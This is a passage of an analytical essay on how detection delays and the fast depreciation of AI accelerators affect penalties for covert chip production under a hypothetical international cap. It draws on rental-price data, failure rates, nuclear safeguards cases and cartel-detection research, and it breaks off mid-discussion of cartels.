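# Detection delay and chip depreciation in deterring covert AI chip production

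## Why the date of discovery matters under a cap on AI chips

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. A production cap would be an international limit on how many accelerators, or how much computing power, the world's chip factories may make in a given period. Governments have not agreed on one, but researchers have drafted agreements that would allow it. Any such agreement would have to deal with covert production, in which a factory makes accelerators above the cap and does not declare them. A penalty deters covert production only if the cheater expects to lose at least as much as it gains, which depends heavily on when the cheating is discovered. The cheater can start earning money from the chips soon after they are made, but an official finding of cheating may come years later, when the chips are worth much less.

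### Why chips are a place to set a limit

Developing a leading AI model takes thousands of accelerators, and very few companies can make them. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes a typical supply chain. Nvidia designs the chip, and Taiwan's TSMC may fabricate the logic circuits in one of its chip factories, or fabs. SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory placed beside the logic. A step called advanced packaging joins the parts, and contract manufacturers assemble the finished systems.

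Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used market data as of July 2026 to measure how concentrated each step is. One firm supplies about 86 per cent of accelerators. Taiwan makes 92 per cent of leading-edge logic, TSMC does roughly 90 per cent of the advanced packaging, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The market for AI models appears less concentrated, with the largest provider accounting for 19 per cent of usage on the platform Akimitsu examined.

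Inspectors would therefore have few places to watch, which is why *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should preserve the narrow supply chain by restricting exports of chipmaking equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that the parties to an agreement could, in the worst case, halt new production altogether. They also judge that nobody can currently build a hidden fab capable of making frontier AI chips. If they are right, covert production in the next few years would mostly happen inside known plants, perhaps as undeclared wafers or as working chips recorded as scrap. Their judgement covers only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty obstacles.

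The chip supply chain may not stay this concentrated. China is investing heavily in its own chipmaking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Yoon et al., 2026) reports assessments of China's position that range from "generations behind" in some segments to near parity with recent Western designs. A second supply chain would give inspectors more plants to cover, including some in a state able to shield them from inspection.

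### The draft agreement of November 2025

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from advanced AI, has proposed an agreement that the United States and China would lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out its full text. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) and require any cluster of accelerators above 16 H100-equivalents (H100e) to be in a declared, monitored facility. One H100e is the computing power of a single H100, and 16 H100e of chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

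Under Article VI of the draft, a technical body would monitor the production of memory and logic, then testing, packaging and assembly, and would track each new accelerator until it is installed in a declared facility. Where tracking is not feasible, production of AI chips would stop until it is. Under paragraph 7, an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips", but the paragraph gives no number. The limits should leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly, while preventing a stockpile that would let a party leave the agreement and build superintelligence quickly. Because the Council decides by consensus, either country could block a cap. Enforcement measures against violators start with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions and can escalate.

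In a later post on cheating by member states, a researcher at MIRI describes inspectors who install cameras, count components at each stage of production and check the disposal of defective parts. The researcher expects these inspections to catch effectively all newly made chips, but guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring overall, for instance because owners hid them before the agreement began. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, that hardware would be worth between $0.3 billion and $16 billion, which is too wide a range to base a penalty on.

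No production cap is in force, and none looks close. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include production caps. Salib (2026) writes in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have since called for slower development of frontier AI. Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, and that the executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China may not be achievable. In November, Udinmwen (2026) described an understanding between Trump and Xi in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, but it concerns military decisions, not chip output.

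The existing rules are export controls, which restrict where chips go but not how many are made. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) covers the latest American rule of this kind. Some chips get past these controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) counts more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China. We can learn little about secret manufacture from diverted chips, but they do suggest that a covert producer would find buyers.

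### Scarcity rent

A cap holds supply below what buyers want, so the price rises until enough of them drop out. Scarcity rent is the part of a chip's price or earnings that exceeds its production cost because supply is limited.

The numbers in this example are invented. An accelerator costs $10,000 to make, including a share of design costs and an ordinary profit. Without a cap, competition holds the price at $10,000, and buyers take 10 million chips a year. An agreement then caps output at 6 million a year. If the buyer of the 6-millionth chip is willing to pay $30,000, the price rises to that level, and $20,000 of it is scarcity rent. A fab that secretly made 10,000 extra chips would collect about $200 million in rent, because so few extra chips would barely lower the price.

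If demand in this example is linear, tightening the cap to 5 million raises the price to $35,000 and the rent to $25,000. A stricter agreement makes each covert chip more profitable, so a penalty that was large enough under a looser cap may become too small.

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* compares that cost with reported selling prices of $30,000 to $40,000 for the B200, a newer accelerator than the H100. The gap is not all scarcity rent, because the estimate covers only manufacturing and leaves out research and development, software and networking. Some of the gap also probably reflects Nvidia's strong market position. This distinction matters less for a covert producer. The design already exists and someone has already paid for it, so an extra chip could bring in most of the gap, minus any discount buyers demand for illicit goods.

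### Becker's condition

How large must a penalty be to cancel a gain like this? The usual starting point is an essay by the economist Gary Becker that first appeared in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated offending as an ordinary economic choice: a person commits an offence if the expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Write G for the gain from the offence, p for the probability of conviction and f for the punishment in money terms. The offender ends up with G if nobody convicts them and with G − f if somebody does. For an offender who is neutral about risk, the average outcome is G − pf, so the offence does not pay when

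p × f ≥ G.

If a cheater gains 100 and has a one-in-four chance of being caught, it takes a penalty of 400 to reduce its average profit to zero. Three times in four the cheater keeps the 100, and one time in four it has a net loss of 300. A penalty that only took back the 100 would leave an average profit of 75.

Polinsky and Shavell (1998) use the same arithmetic in *Public Enforcement of Law* and trace it to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. In their example, a harm of $1,000 and a 25 per cent chance of detection call for a fine of $4,000. They base the fine on the harm because they want people to go ahead whenever their gain exceeds the harm they cause. Parties to a production cap would presumably want no covert production at all, so the expected penalty would have to exceed the cheater's gain.

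For a risk-neutral offender, only the probability of detection, p, multiplied by the fine, f, matters, so a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000 deters exactly as well as a one-in-four chance of losing 400. Polinsky and Shavell point out that an enforcer can therefore raise fines and spend less on detection, until the fine equals everything the offender owns. Penalties under a chip cap could reach their limit quickly, because a government will pay only what other governments can make it pay. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, offsetting the $200 million of rent in the earlier illustration would take a $2 billion penalty.

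The penalty needed to deter offenders also depends on their attitude to risk. Cautious offenders need a smaller penalty, while offenders who like risk respond more to the probability of punishment than to its size. Becker saw signs of the second pattern in American crime data from the 1960s. It is not known whether chipmakers and governments respond the same way.

### What the condition leaves out

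Becker's condition has no term for the time between the offence and the conviction, although Becker did account for time within a sentence by valuing imprisonment as the discounted sum of the earnings that the prisoner forgoes. The omission matters little when the interval is a few weeks, but under a chip cap it could last years. The interval has two parts. The detection lag runs from the start of covert production to an official finding that it happened, and the enforcement delay runs from that finding to the moment the cheater feels the penalty.

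Suppose a fab gains its 100 in the first year, inspectors establish the violation in the fourth, and the penalty of 400 takes effect in the sixth. If the fab values money 10 per cent less for each year of delay, a loss of 400 five years away is equivalent to a loss of about 236 today. A one-in-four chance of that loss has an expected cost of about 59. The penalty would meet Becker's condition exactly if it were immediate, but with the delay it offsets only about three-fifths of the gain. The agreement might also collapse before the sixth year, in which case the fab would pay nothing.

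A covert plant can keep producing until it is caught, so three years undetected may bring three years' worth of economic rent.

Delay weakens confiscation in a different way, because accelerators age fast. Scher and colleagues put their life cycle at typically only a few years. If a chip lost 30 per cent of its value each year (an invented rate), one that sold for $30,000 would be worth about $7,200 four years later. An enforcer who had counted on seizure for a large part of the penalty would then recover only about a quarter of the chip's original price.

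### Three cheaters

The damage that delay does depends on who is cheating, because the gain takes a different form in each case.

A fab that sells covert chips makes its gain at the moment of sale, so the buyer bears the loss if the chips later depreciate or are seized. A penalty on the fab has to reach its money or its lawful business. The enforcer can at least penalize the lawful business long after the covert chips have become obsolete.

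An operator that keeps the chips and rents out their computing power earns its profit gradually. If a chip brings in $12,000 in its first year and its income falls by 30 per cent each year after that (illustrative figures, before running costs), it earns about $30,400 over four years, two-thirds of it in the first two. Discovery at the end of the second year would cut off roughly $10,000 per chip, while discovery at the end of the fourth would cut off very little. Seizure can therefore deter this kind of cheater if it comes early.

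A state may care only about the AI that the chips make possible, not revenue, and then the relevant interval is the time it needs to build that AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the draft's prohibited threshold of 10²⁴ operations. At the same efficiency, 10,000 of them, the low end of the MIRI guess, would take little more than a day. The drafters deliberately set that threshold low, and crossing it falls far short of a decisive strategic advantage. Still, an enforcer risks more from late detection when the cheater is a state rather than a fab, because it could lose the whole contest and not just some money. Confiscating the chips also does not take away the finished model, which is a file that its owner can copy. MIRI's post distinguishes deterrence by punishment, which threatens severe penalties, from deterrence by denial, which keeps the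 forbidden project from succeeding. Fines are a form of punishment, and a state that expects to win before anyone can collect them has little reason to fear them.

The next sections cover how fast accelerators lose value and then how long covert production could stay hidden, because the penalty calculation depends on both. Later sections cover the choice of discount rate, the timing of the penalty and its basis (profit, sale value, harm or the capability gained), followed by a worked test of a complete penalty schedule.

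## How fast AI chips lose value, and how a cap would change that

"Depreciation" can mean four things: a chip physically fails, better chips make it obsolete, its owner's accountants write off its cost over a set number of years, or its rental or resale price falls. A cheater's earnings depend on that price, so the depreciation rate, δ, has to be based on prices. Failure and obsolescence matter because they push prices down. Accounting schedules don't affect what a chip earns, although much of the public argument is about them.

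Economists define economic depreciation as the rate at which the rental value of an asset of one fixed vintage falls with age. "Fixed vintage" means following one product, such as the H100, instead of whatever chip is best at the time. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) applies this definition to AI models, and it works equally well for chips.

In the calculations below, a chip's annual earnings fall from R to R × e^(−δt) after t years. With δ = 0.35, the chip loses about 30 per cent of its earning power each year and half in two years. With δ = 0.05, it loses about 5 per cent each year and half in 14 years. Given two prices, δ is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the earlier price to the later one, divided by the number of years between them.

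Depreciation rates calculated from rents understate how fast a chip's earnings fall, because running costs do not fall with the rent. If the rent drops from $2.00 to $1.00 an hour while power and upkeep stay at $0.40, the owner's earnings drop from $1.60 to $0.60.

### How often chips fail

Accelerators are widely said to fail at a rate of 9 per cent a year. The figure comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training a large model on about 16,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual name for Nvidia's accelerators). Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed 58.7 per cent of them to GPU problems. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, explains that people get 9 per cent by scaling the 220 stoppages caused by faulty GPUs and their memory up to a full year, then dividing by the number of chips. But Meta was counting interruptions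 to a job, which a single fault can cause because all the chips work in step, and most GPU memory errors clear after a restart.

Interruptions can far outnumber broken machines. A later paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), describes a run on 32,000 GPUs with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, or 84 a year for every 100 servers. If each had meant a dead server, most of the fleet would have died within about a year, yet the run spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time on useful training. In one category, numerical errors, engineers traced 37 interruptions to seven machines.

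Counts of replaced cards are harder to find. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) analysed 855 days of error logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 GPUs. Its GPU servers were available 99.5 per cent of the time. Staff cleared many serious errors with a reset or reboot, and replaced a GPU if it repeatedly failed to substitute spare memory for faulty memory. Zeoli reports that six of Delta's cards were replaced, four of 448 A100s (the H100's predecessor, launched in 2020) over 895 days and two of 608 H100s over 146 days. The annual replacement rate was therefore 0.36 per cent for the A100 and 0.82 per cent for the H100.

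These rates imply four replaced A100s and only two H100s. Two replacements are statistically consistent with a true H100 rate of anywhere from about 0.1 to 3 per cent a year. Delta's users also did not work the chips very hard. Cui and colleagues report average utilization of about 51 per cent for the A100s and 20 per cent for the H100s, so a commercial operator would probably see more failures. Even a rate of 3 per cent would add only 0.03 to δ.

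Retirements of older chips also suggest that owners usually stop wanting them before they fail. According to Zeoli, Google's cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after that chip's launch, and Microsoft's cloud retired the V100 after eight. Neither company did so because the chips had stopped working.

### The dispute over three-year and six-year lives

Accountants spread the cost of a chip over its assumed useful life. Amazon lengthened the life it assumed for servers from three years to four in January 2020. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all assuming six years by 2023. CoreWeave, which mainly rents out accelerators, also uses six years, while its competitors Lambda and Nebius use five years and four years respectively.

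In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the largest cloud companies of understating depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 by assuming useful lives that were too long. Nvidia's chief financial officer replied that A100s sold six years earlier were still running at full utilization. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* covers both claims. It also supports Nvidia's side by reporting that in August 2026 CoreWeave disclosed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch.

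A fully utilized chip can still lose value, because the rent it earns can fall. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020, and Zeoli puts the market rent six years later at $1.02 to $1.58, between a quarter and two-fifths of the original. That is a fall of about 18 per cent a year, or a δ of 0.2, even though the chip has lasted as long as Nvidia says.

Zeoli also calculates the cash that one H100 would have earned. The chip cost $40,000 in the second half of 2023, including its share of the server and network, and its owner rents it out 70 per cent of the time at each year's market rates. After running costs, it brings in $32,500 in the first year, $17,800 in the second and $14,700 in the third. Zeoli assumes about $12,000 in each of the next three years. About half of the six-year total arrives in the first two years, while the accounts show the same depreciation charge of $6,667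 every year. A six-year schedule is compatible with a slow decline, a fast decline or, as here, a fast decline followed by a flat stretch. An enforcer who estimated δ from a cheater's published accounts could therefore put it far too high or far too low.

SiliconANGLE argues that long lives are realistic because chips move down through a series of uses. They spend one or two years training leading models, then a couple of years answering users' requests in real time, then a couple more on work that can wait. This argument holds only if there are enough buyers at each stage. Many of the companies SiliconANGLE covers also sponsor it.

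Mihir Kshirsagar doubts that those buyers exist. In *AI Chip Lifespans*, a commentary from Princeton University's technology policy centre (CITP), he points out that Nvidia sells more than $115 billion of data-centre products a year, far more than the traditional market for used chips could absorb. A buyer of used chips also needs power, cooling and a suitable building, and the companies that have these are largely the same ones that would be selling. If they all want to replace their H100s at once, few other companies can take the old ones.

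Kshirsagar also cited the fall in H100 rents from over $8 an hour to around $2.50. By 17 December 2025, the data firm Silicon Data put rents at $2.10 for the H100 and $1.35 for the A100. Kshirsagar concluded that owners were receiving their operating costs plus a small margin. That conclusion has held up poorly. Zeoli estimates the cash cost of running an A100 at about $0.40 an hour, mostly for data centre space, which leaves the owner about 60 to 75 per cent of the rent. The estimate leaves out staff and idle time, but these would have to be very large to reduce the owner's share to a small margin. Rents also rose soon afterwards.

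### What rents did between 2023 and 2026

The longest public price series comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index that combines hourly prices from cloud companies and marketplaces with, for the H100, surveys of contract prices. The same page lists price ranges for one-year contracts, and the table below uses the midpoint of each.

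| Period | H100, one-year contract ($ per hour) | H100, composite index ($ per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 3.05 | n/a |
| Second half of 2023 | 2.98 | 6.62 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 2.30 | 4.44 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 1.95 | 3.60 |
| October 2025 | 1.70 | 2.84 |
| March 2026 | 2.35 | 2.80 |

Up to October 2025, the one-year contract price fell at a rate of about 0.23 a year and the composite at about 0.41. Part of the steeper fall was probably caused by the end of a shortage rather than by ageing. In 2023, customers who needed an H100 at short notice paid a large premium, which shrank as more chips arrived.

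The contract price then rose by 38 per cent in five months. Adding those months to the series cuts the average one-year rate from 0.23 to 0.09. A few months of rising prices can therefore more than halve an estimate of δ based on two or three years of prices.

The composite hardly moved during the same winter, and Zeoli reports that it stood at $2.75 in September 2026. The two series differ because the composite gives most weight to the big cloud companies, which seldom change their on-demand prices. When demand surges, they run out of chips before they raise the price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found no on-demand capacity left for any type of GPU in early 2026. A price at which nobody can rent a chip is a poor guide to what a covert operator could charge. Prices in one-year contracts are better evidence, because contracts make up most of the rental business by value.

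Rents for older chips also recovered. Ornn, which publishes a rental price index, reports in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that the hourly rent of an A100 rose by 20 per cent between March and September 2026. The share of listed A100s that customers were renting rose from 74 to 90 per cent, even though providers listed 13 per cent more. CoreWeave's chief executive said in August that prices for earlier generations were "at or above" their level years earlier. At the end of November, Phillips (2026) used data from Silicon Data and the payments firm Ramp in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* to show that GPU rents had risen over the year, while the price of tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies bill for, had fallen.

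By then the market was turning again. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes excess supply that appeared within a few weeks. Brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suspect that some AI start-ups had committed to more servers than they could use. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, from $15.50 to about $11. Parekh links the glut to chips that Anthropic had handed back and to new curbs on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips abroad, which freed capacity for others. It is too early to tell whether 2026 was a pause in the decline or the start of a slower decline.

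### Resale prices and long contracts

Resale prices show a faster decline. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, collected eBay prices while building a working AI cluster from 128 discarded V100s. The V100 launched in 2018 at $10,000 and sold for $60 in March 2026, a depreciation rate of about 0.65 a year. The 40-gigabyte A100 fell from $12,000 in 2020 to $1,900, a rate of about 0.32.

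Cao and colleagues fit curves in which chips lose value faster as they age, but their data begin only three or four years after each launch, so the early part of each curve is an extrapolation. The price of a V100 fell from about $200 in mid-2024 to $60 or less by March 2026, but that may be because Nvidia's main software platform dropped support for that generation in August 2025. A manufacturer can apparently make a chip obsolete by ending its software support, and a cap on production would not prevent that.

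The eBay price of a bare card is also a poor guide to the value of a chip in a running data centre. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *The Second Contract*, notes that operators rarely move installed racks, and that the loan agreements of CoreWeave and two similar companies forbid them to sell GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. So Kshirsagar is probably right that the resale market is thin, but the chips still have value because their owners can rent them out. Rents are the better measure of that value for a covert operator, while resale prices matter more to an enforcer who plans to seize chips and sell them.

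Long contracts offer another way to estimate δ. If a five-year contract charged the average rent expected over its term, its discount against a one-month rental would reveal the expected rate of decline. Ornn puts the five-year price at 80 per cent of the one-month price for the A100, 60 per cent for the H100, 54 per cent for the B200 and 44 per cent for the H200, an H100 with more memory. These ratios imply a δ of about 0.09 for the A100, 0.23 for the H100, 0.28 for the B200 and 0.39 for the H200. Ornn's prices are analysts' estimates, and nobody is obliged to trade at them.

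Signed contracts show larger discounts. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares them by revenue per megawatt of data-centre power. CoreWeave's deals of three to six months bring in about $40 million per megawatt a year, while five-year deals at other companies bring in between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. Read the same way, that gap would imply a δ of roughly 0.35 to 0.8. This is almost certainly too high, because customers who commit for five years get a discount for removing the owner's risk, and the companies signed these deals at different times and for different equipment. Ornn's ratios may include some of the same discount, so they too are more likely to overstate the expected decline than to understate it.

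### What makes a working chip obsolete

An old chip that still works does the same number of calculations per second as when it was new. What its owner earns per hour is

p × q − c,

where p is the market price of a unit of computing, q is the chip's output in those units, and c is the cost of power and upkeep. Since q barely changes and c changes slowly, the owner's earnings shrink mainly because p falls. And p falls when the supply of computing grows faster than the demand for it. New chips do most of this, because each generation gives more computing for the same money.

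The events of 2026 fit this account. SemiAnalysis reports that server memory prices rose four- to fivefold in a year, which led some operators to delay or abandon new installations. The supply that the market had expected did not arrive, and rents rose for H100s already running. This resembles a cap on production, but it is not a clean test because demand was also rising fast. Anthropic's annualized revenue, for example, nearly tripled in one quarter. The same process happened in reverse during the November glut, when more chips came up for rent and their owners cut prices.

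Two other causes of obsolescence would remain under a cap. One is running cost. Cao and colleagues found that old GPUs use far more energy per token, so their cluster made financial sense only where electricity was cheap. Kshirsagar adds that when a data centre's power supply is limited, a newer chip could earn more revenue from each kilowatt that an old chip uses. A cap would leave fewer new chips to use that power, so this pressure should ease, but it would not disappear.

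The other is better software. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* finds that the quality-adjusted price of running AI models falls by about 70 per cent a year. At that pace, a chip has to produce 3.3 times as much each year to bring in the same revenue. More efficient models can make this possible, and they evidently helped in 2026, since rents rose while token prices fell. But Phillips reports that companies' spending on AI slowed sharply even as they used more of it. If buyers eventually want only so much AI output, more efficient software will lower the rent of every chip, and a limit on hardware will not stop it.

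### A cap on computing power and a cap on chips

A production cap could limit the number of chips or the computing power they add. A chipmaker could read the MIRI draft's cap as a limit on the number of chips. The choice makes a large difference to δ, as an example with invented figures shows.

The world has 10 million H100e of computing power, and buyers spend a fixed $20 million an hour on it, so the price is $2.00 per H100e-hour. The chip provides one H100e and costs $0.40 an hour to run, so its owner earns $1.60 an hour at the start.

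Without a cap, the total stock of computing power grows by 25 per cent a year. After four years the stock is 24.4 million H100e, the price is $0.82, and the owner earns $0.42. In the eighth year the price drops below the running cost, so the owner switches off the chip even though it still works.

If an agreement limits production to 800,000 H100e of new computing power a year, while owners retire 400,000 H100e of old chips, the stock grows by only 400,000 H100e a year. After four years, the stock is 11.6 million H100e, the price is $1.72, and the owner earns $1.32.

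Suppose instead that the agreement allows 800,000 chips a year, however powerful, with the same retirements. Each chip made in the first year provides 1.4 H100e, and new chips improve by 40 per cent each year after that. After four years the stock is 16.4 million H100e, the price is $1.22, and the owner earns $0.82.

| Owner's earnings per hour (illustration) | No cap | Cap on number of chips | Cap on computing power |
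|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $1.60 | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| After 2 years | $0.88 | $1.28 | $1.45 |
| After 4 years | $0.42 | $0.82 | $1.32 |
| After 8 years | switched off | $0.04 | $1.12 |
| Average δ over the first 4 years | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

In this example, a cap on the number of chips only postpones obsolescence. The decline averages 0.11 a year in the first two years and 0.22 in the next two, and by the eighth year the chip earns almost nothing. Real designs might improve faster than 40 per cent a year under such a cap, because a chipmaker that can sell only a limited number of chips has a strong incentive to make each one as powerful as possible. A single δ therefore describes this kind of cap badly, and a schedule based on one would need regular revision.

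A cap on computing power needs an official rating for each chip, and ratings do not always match earnings. Ornn calculates that, on one widely used open model, a fully used A100 produces a million output tokens for $0.12 and a fully used H100 does so for $0.27, even though the H100 is much faster by its specifications. The two figures come from different software setups. Under a cap, producers would have an incentive to design chips that earn more than other chips with the same rating.

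The example's least realistic assumption is that spending stays fixed. If spending grew by 10 per cent a year, the average rates over four years would be 0.17 without a cap, 0.04 with a cap on numbers and −0.07 with a cap on computing power. In the last case, the owner of a four-year-old chip would earn more from it than when it was new. The ranking of the three cases stays the same, but the levels depend on demand at least as much as on the cap.

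### A range for the calculations to come

The penalty calculations will use two illustrative values of δ. The first, 0.35, represents rapid obsolescence. It lies between the two rates at which H100 rents fell up to October 2025, is close to the rate at which used A100s lost value, and matches the 30 per cent yearly loss in the earlier examples. The second, 0.05, represents chip scarcity under a cap on computing power. Nobody has observed a market under such a cap, so this value rests on the invented example and on the general behaviour of rents in 2026. After four years, a chip keeps 25 per cent of its earning power at the first rate and 82 per cent at the second.

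Depreciation can fall outside the range between these two values. Used V100s lost value at a rate above 0.35, and in early 2026 the rate for H100 contracts was negative. A cap on the number of chips would probably put δ between the two values at first and closer to the upper one later.

Rental prices after an agreement took effect would soon show whether an estimate of δ was wrong. The best test is to track rents for one chip model, on contracts of one fixed length, for at least two years. The owner's earnings after running costs should halve in two years if δ is 0.35, and fall by about a tenth if it is 0.05. If a chip still earned 80 per cent of what it first earned after two years, 0.35 would be far too high. If it earned 60 per cent, 0.05 would be far too low, and inspectors might ask whether undeclared chips were adding to supply. A fall in rents would be weak evidence of cheating by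 itself, since weaker demand or better software would also lower them.

Two other signs of fast depreciation would be visible without price data. If owners switch off or scrap working chips after four or five years, the chips are becoming obsolete quickly, whatever the owners' accounts assume. And if owners had to replace more than 5 per cent of their chips each year because of failures, a δ of 0.05 would be too low unless rents were rising. Existing evidence suggests much lower failure rates, but it comes mostly from chips less than six years old. Cao and colleagues, whose V100s were older, kept 10 per cent more GPUs than they needed, as spares in case of faults. Under a cap, owners would have good reason to run their chips for more than six years, so failure rates from today's fleets may understate the rates under a cap.

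## How long covert production could stay hidden

The cheater's profit depends on δ and on the detection lag, which has three parts. First, somebody has to notice a signal, such as a purchase with no obvious purpose or a discrepancy in a count. Analysts then have to rule out innocent explanations until they firmly suspect a violation. Finally, the responsible body has to establish the violation officially, often while the accused party denies it and restricts access.

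Estimating each part of the detection lag separately is useful because the average lengths add up to the average total lag. Suppose the first signal takes 10 months on average, firm suspicion another 10 and the official finding 10 more (invented figures). The average lag is then two and a half years, and the detection rate λ is 1/2.5, or 0.4 a year.

If λ is constant, the chance that production is still hidden after t years is e^(−λt). This formula is convenient but overstates the chance of early discovery. With λ at 0.4 a year, it gives a 33 per cent chance of discovery within the first year. If each of the three parts of the delay instead ends at its own constant rate, with the same 10-month averages, the chance is only 12 per cent, because all three have to finish within the year. By five years, the chance is higher in the three-part model, at 94 per cent compared with 86 per cent for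 a constant λ. A constant λ therefore somewhat understates the profit from chips that lose value quickly, since they earn most of their money early, when discovery is least likely.

### Four hidden nuclear plants and one chip order

Nuclear safeguards are the closest precedent for a production cap. Governments have accepted limits on what they may make, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check declared sites, but several states have built undeclared plants. The table also includes the best-known case of chips reaching a forbidden customer. Some of the starting dates are approximate.

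| Case | Work began | First outside suspicion | Public disclosure | Official finding | Years from start to finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, uranium enrichment | 1982 | Late 1980s | Mid-1991 | July 1991 | 9 |
| Iran, Natanz enrichment plant | About 2000 | 2002 or earlier | August 2002 | September 2005 | 5 |
| Iran, Fordow enrichment plant | 2006 (Iran says 2007) | By about 2007 | September 2009 | November 2009 | 3 |
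| Syria, Al Kibar reactor | About 2001 | About 2005 | April 2008 | June 2011 | 10 |
| TSMC dies in Huawei accelerators | Probably 2023 | October 2024 | October 2024 | January 2025 | About 2 |

Iraq began its secret enrichment programme after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre and found the declared nuclear fuel in order, while enrichment research went on in other buildings at the same complex. Western governments noticed suspicious purchases in the late 1980s, but they did not detect Iraq's main method, which used large electromagnets to separate uranium. It was discovered only after the Gulf War, when a defector described it and inspectors searched for the equipment. Without the war, detection would probably have taken longer than nine years.

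An Iranian opposition group named the Natanz site in August 2002, about two years after construction began, and inspectors first visited in February 2003. The IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, based on a much wider set of undeclared activities. The finding came about five years after construction began at Natanz and 20 years after Iran started its centrifuge research in 1985.

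American officials said in 2009 that they had watched Iran's Fordow site for several years before they were confident that it was meant for enrichment. The United States, Britain and France disclosed the site that September, a few days after Iran had written to the IAEA about it. Two months later, the IAEA's Board criticized Iran for failing to declare the plant.

The three parts of the lag are easiest to separate in the Syrian case. American intelligence had signs of a joint project between Syria and North Korea about four years after construction began, and obtained photographs from inside the building about two years later, in 2007. Israel destroyed the reactor that September. Syria then restricted the inspectors' access, and the Board did not find Syria in non-compliance until 2011. Better sensors would not have shortened the four years between the photographs and that finding, a delay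 about as long as the one between the start of construction and the first signs.

The average for the four nuclear cases is a little under seven years, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.15. But these lags run from the start of construction. Natanz and Fordow had not yet enriched any uranium when they became public, and Israel bombed Al Kibar before it operated. The penalty calculation requires a lag measured from the start of production, which would be shorter in all three cases. If a secret plant is discovered during construction, the cheater has spent a great deal of money and earned nothing.

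In the chip case, American rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since September 2020. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei accelerator and found a die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, that TSMC had made. Investigators connected it to an ordinary commercial order from the Chinese chip designer Sophgo, which denied having any business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and in January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Sophgo on its export blacklist. The table loosely calls this an "official finding", but it was an administrative listing, not a ruling on what TSMC had done. Outside analysts later estimated that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies.

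The case is only weak evidence about covert production, because TSMC's own production records included the dies, and the deception was about who would receive them. Inspectors counting wafers under a production cap would have counted these wafers too. The way the first signal arose is more useful evidence. Huawei's accelerator had been on sale for about a year before the TechInsights discovery, so regular teardowns of accelerators on the market might have produced the signal much sooner.

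### What caught cartels reveal

Five cases are too few to estimate a rate, but economists have far more data on price-fixing cartels. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, used the duration of known conspiracies to estimate that American authorities had at most a 13 to 17 per cent chance of catching a conspiracy in any given year. Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008), in *Cartels*, applied a similar method to every cartel that the European Commission had convicted since 1969 and found a chance of about 13 per cent. Taken at face value, these figures imply an average lag of six to eight years before detection, close to the nuclear average.

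As Harrington and Wei (2017) explain in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, a cartel can end because the authorities discover it or because its members fall out. The durations of discovered cartels show how often cartels end overall, but not how often they end for each reason. The well-known estimate of 15 per cent is therefore an upper limit on the yearly chance of discovery.

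The limit is compatible with almost any share of cartels escaping. In the simplest version of the model, where a cartel that has just collapsed is as likely to be found as an active one,

share that escapes = 1 − (yearly chance of discovery ÷ yearly chance of ending).

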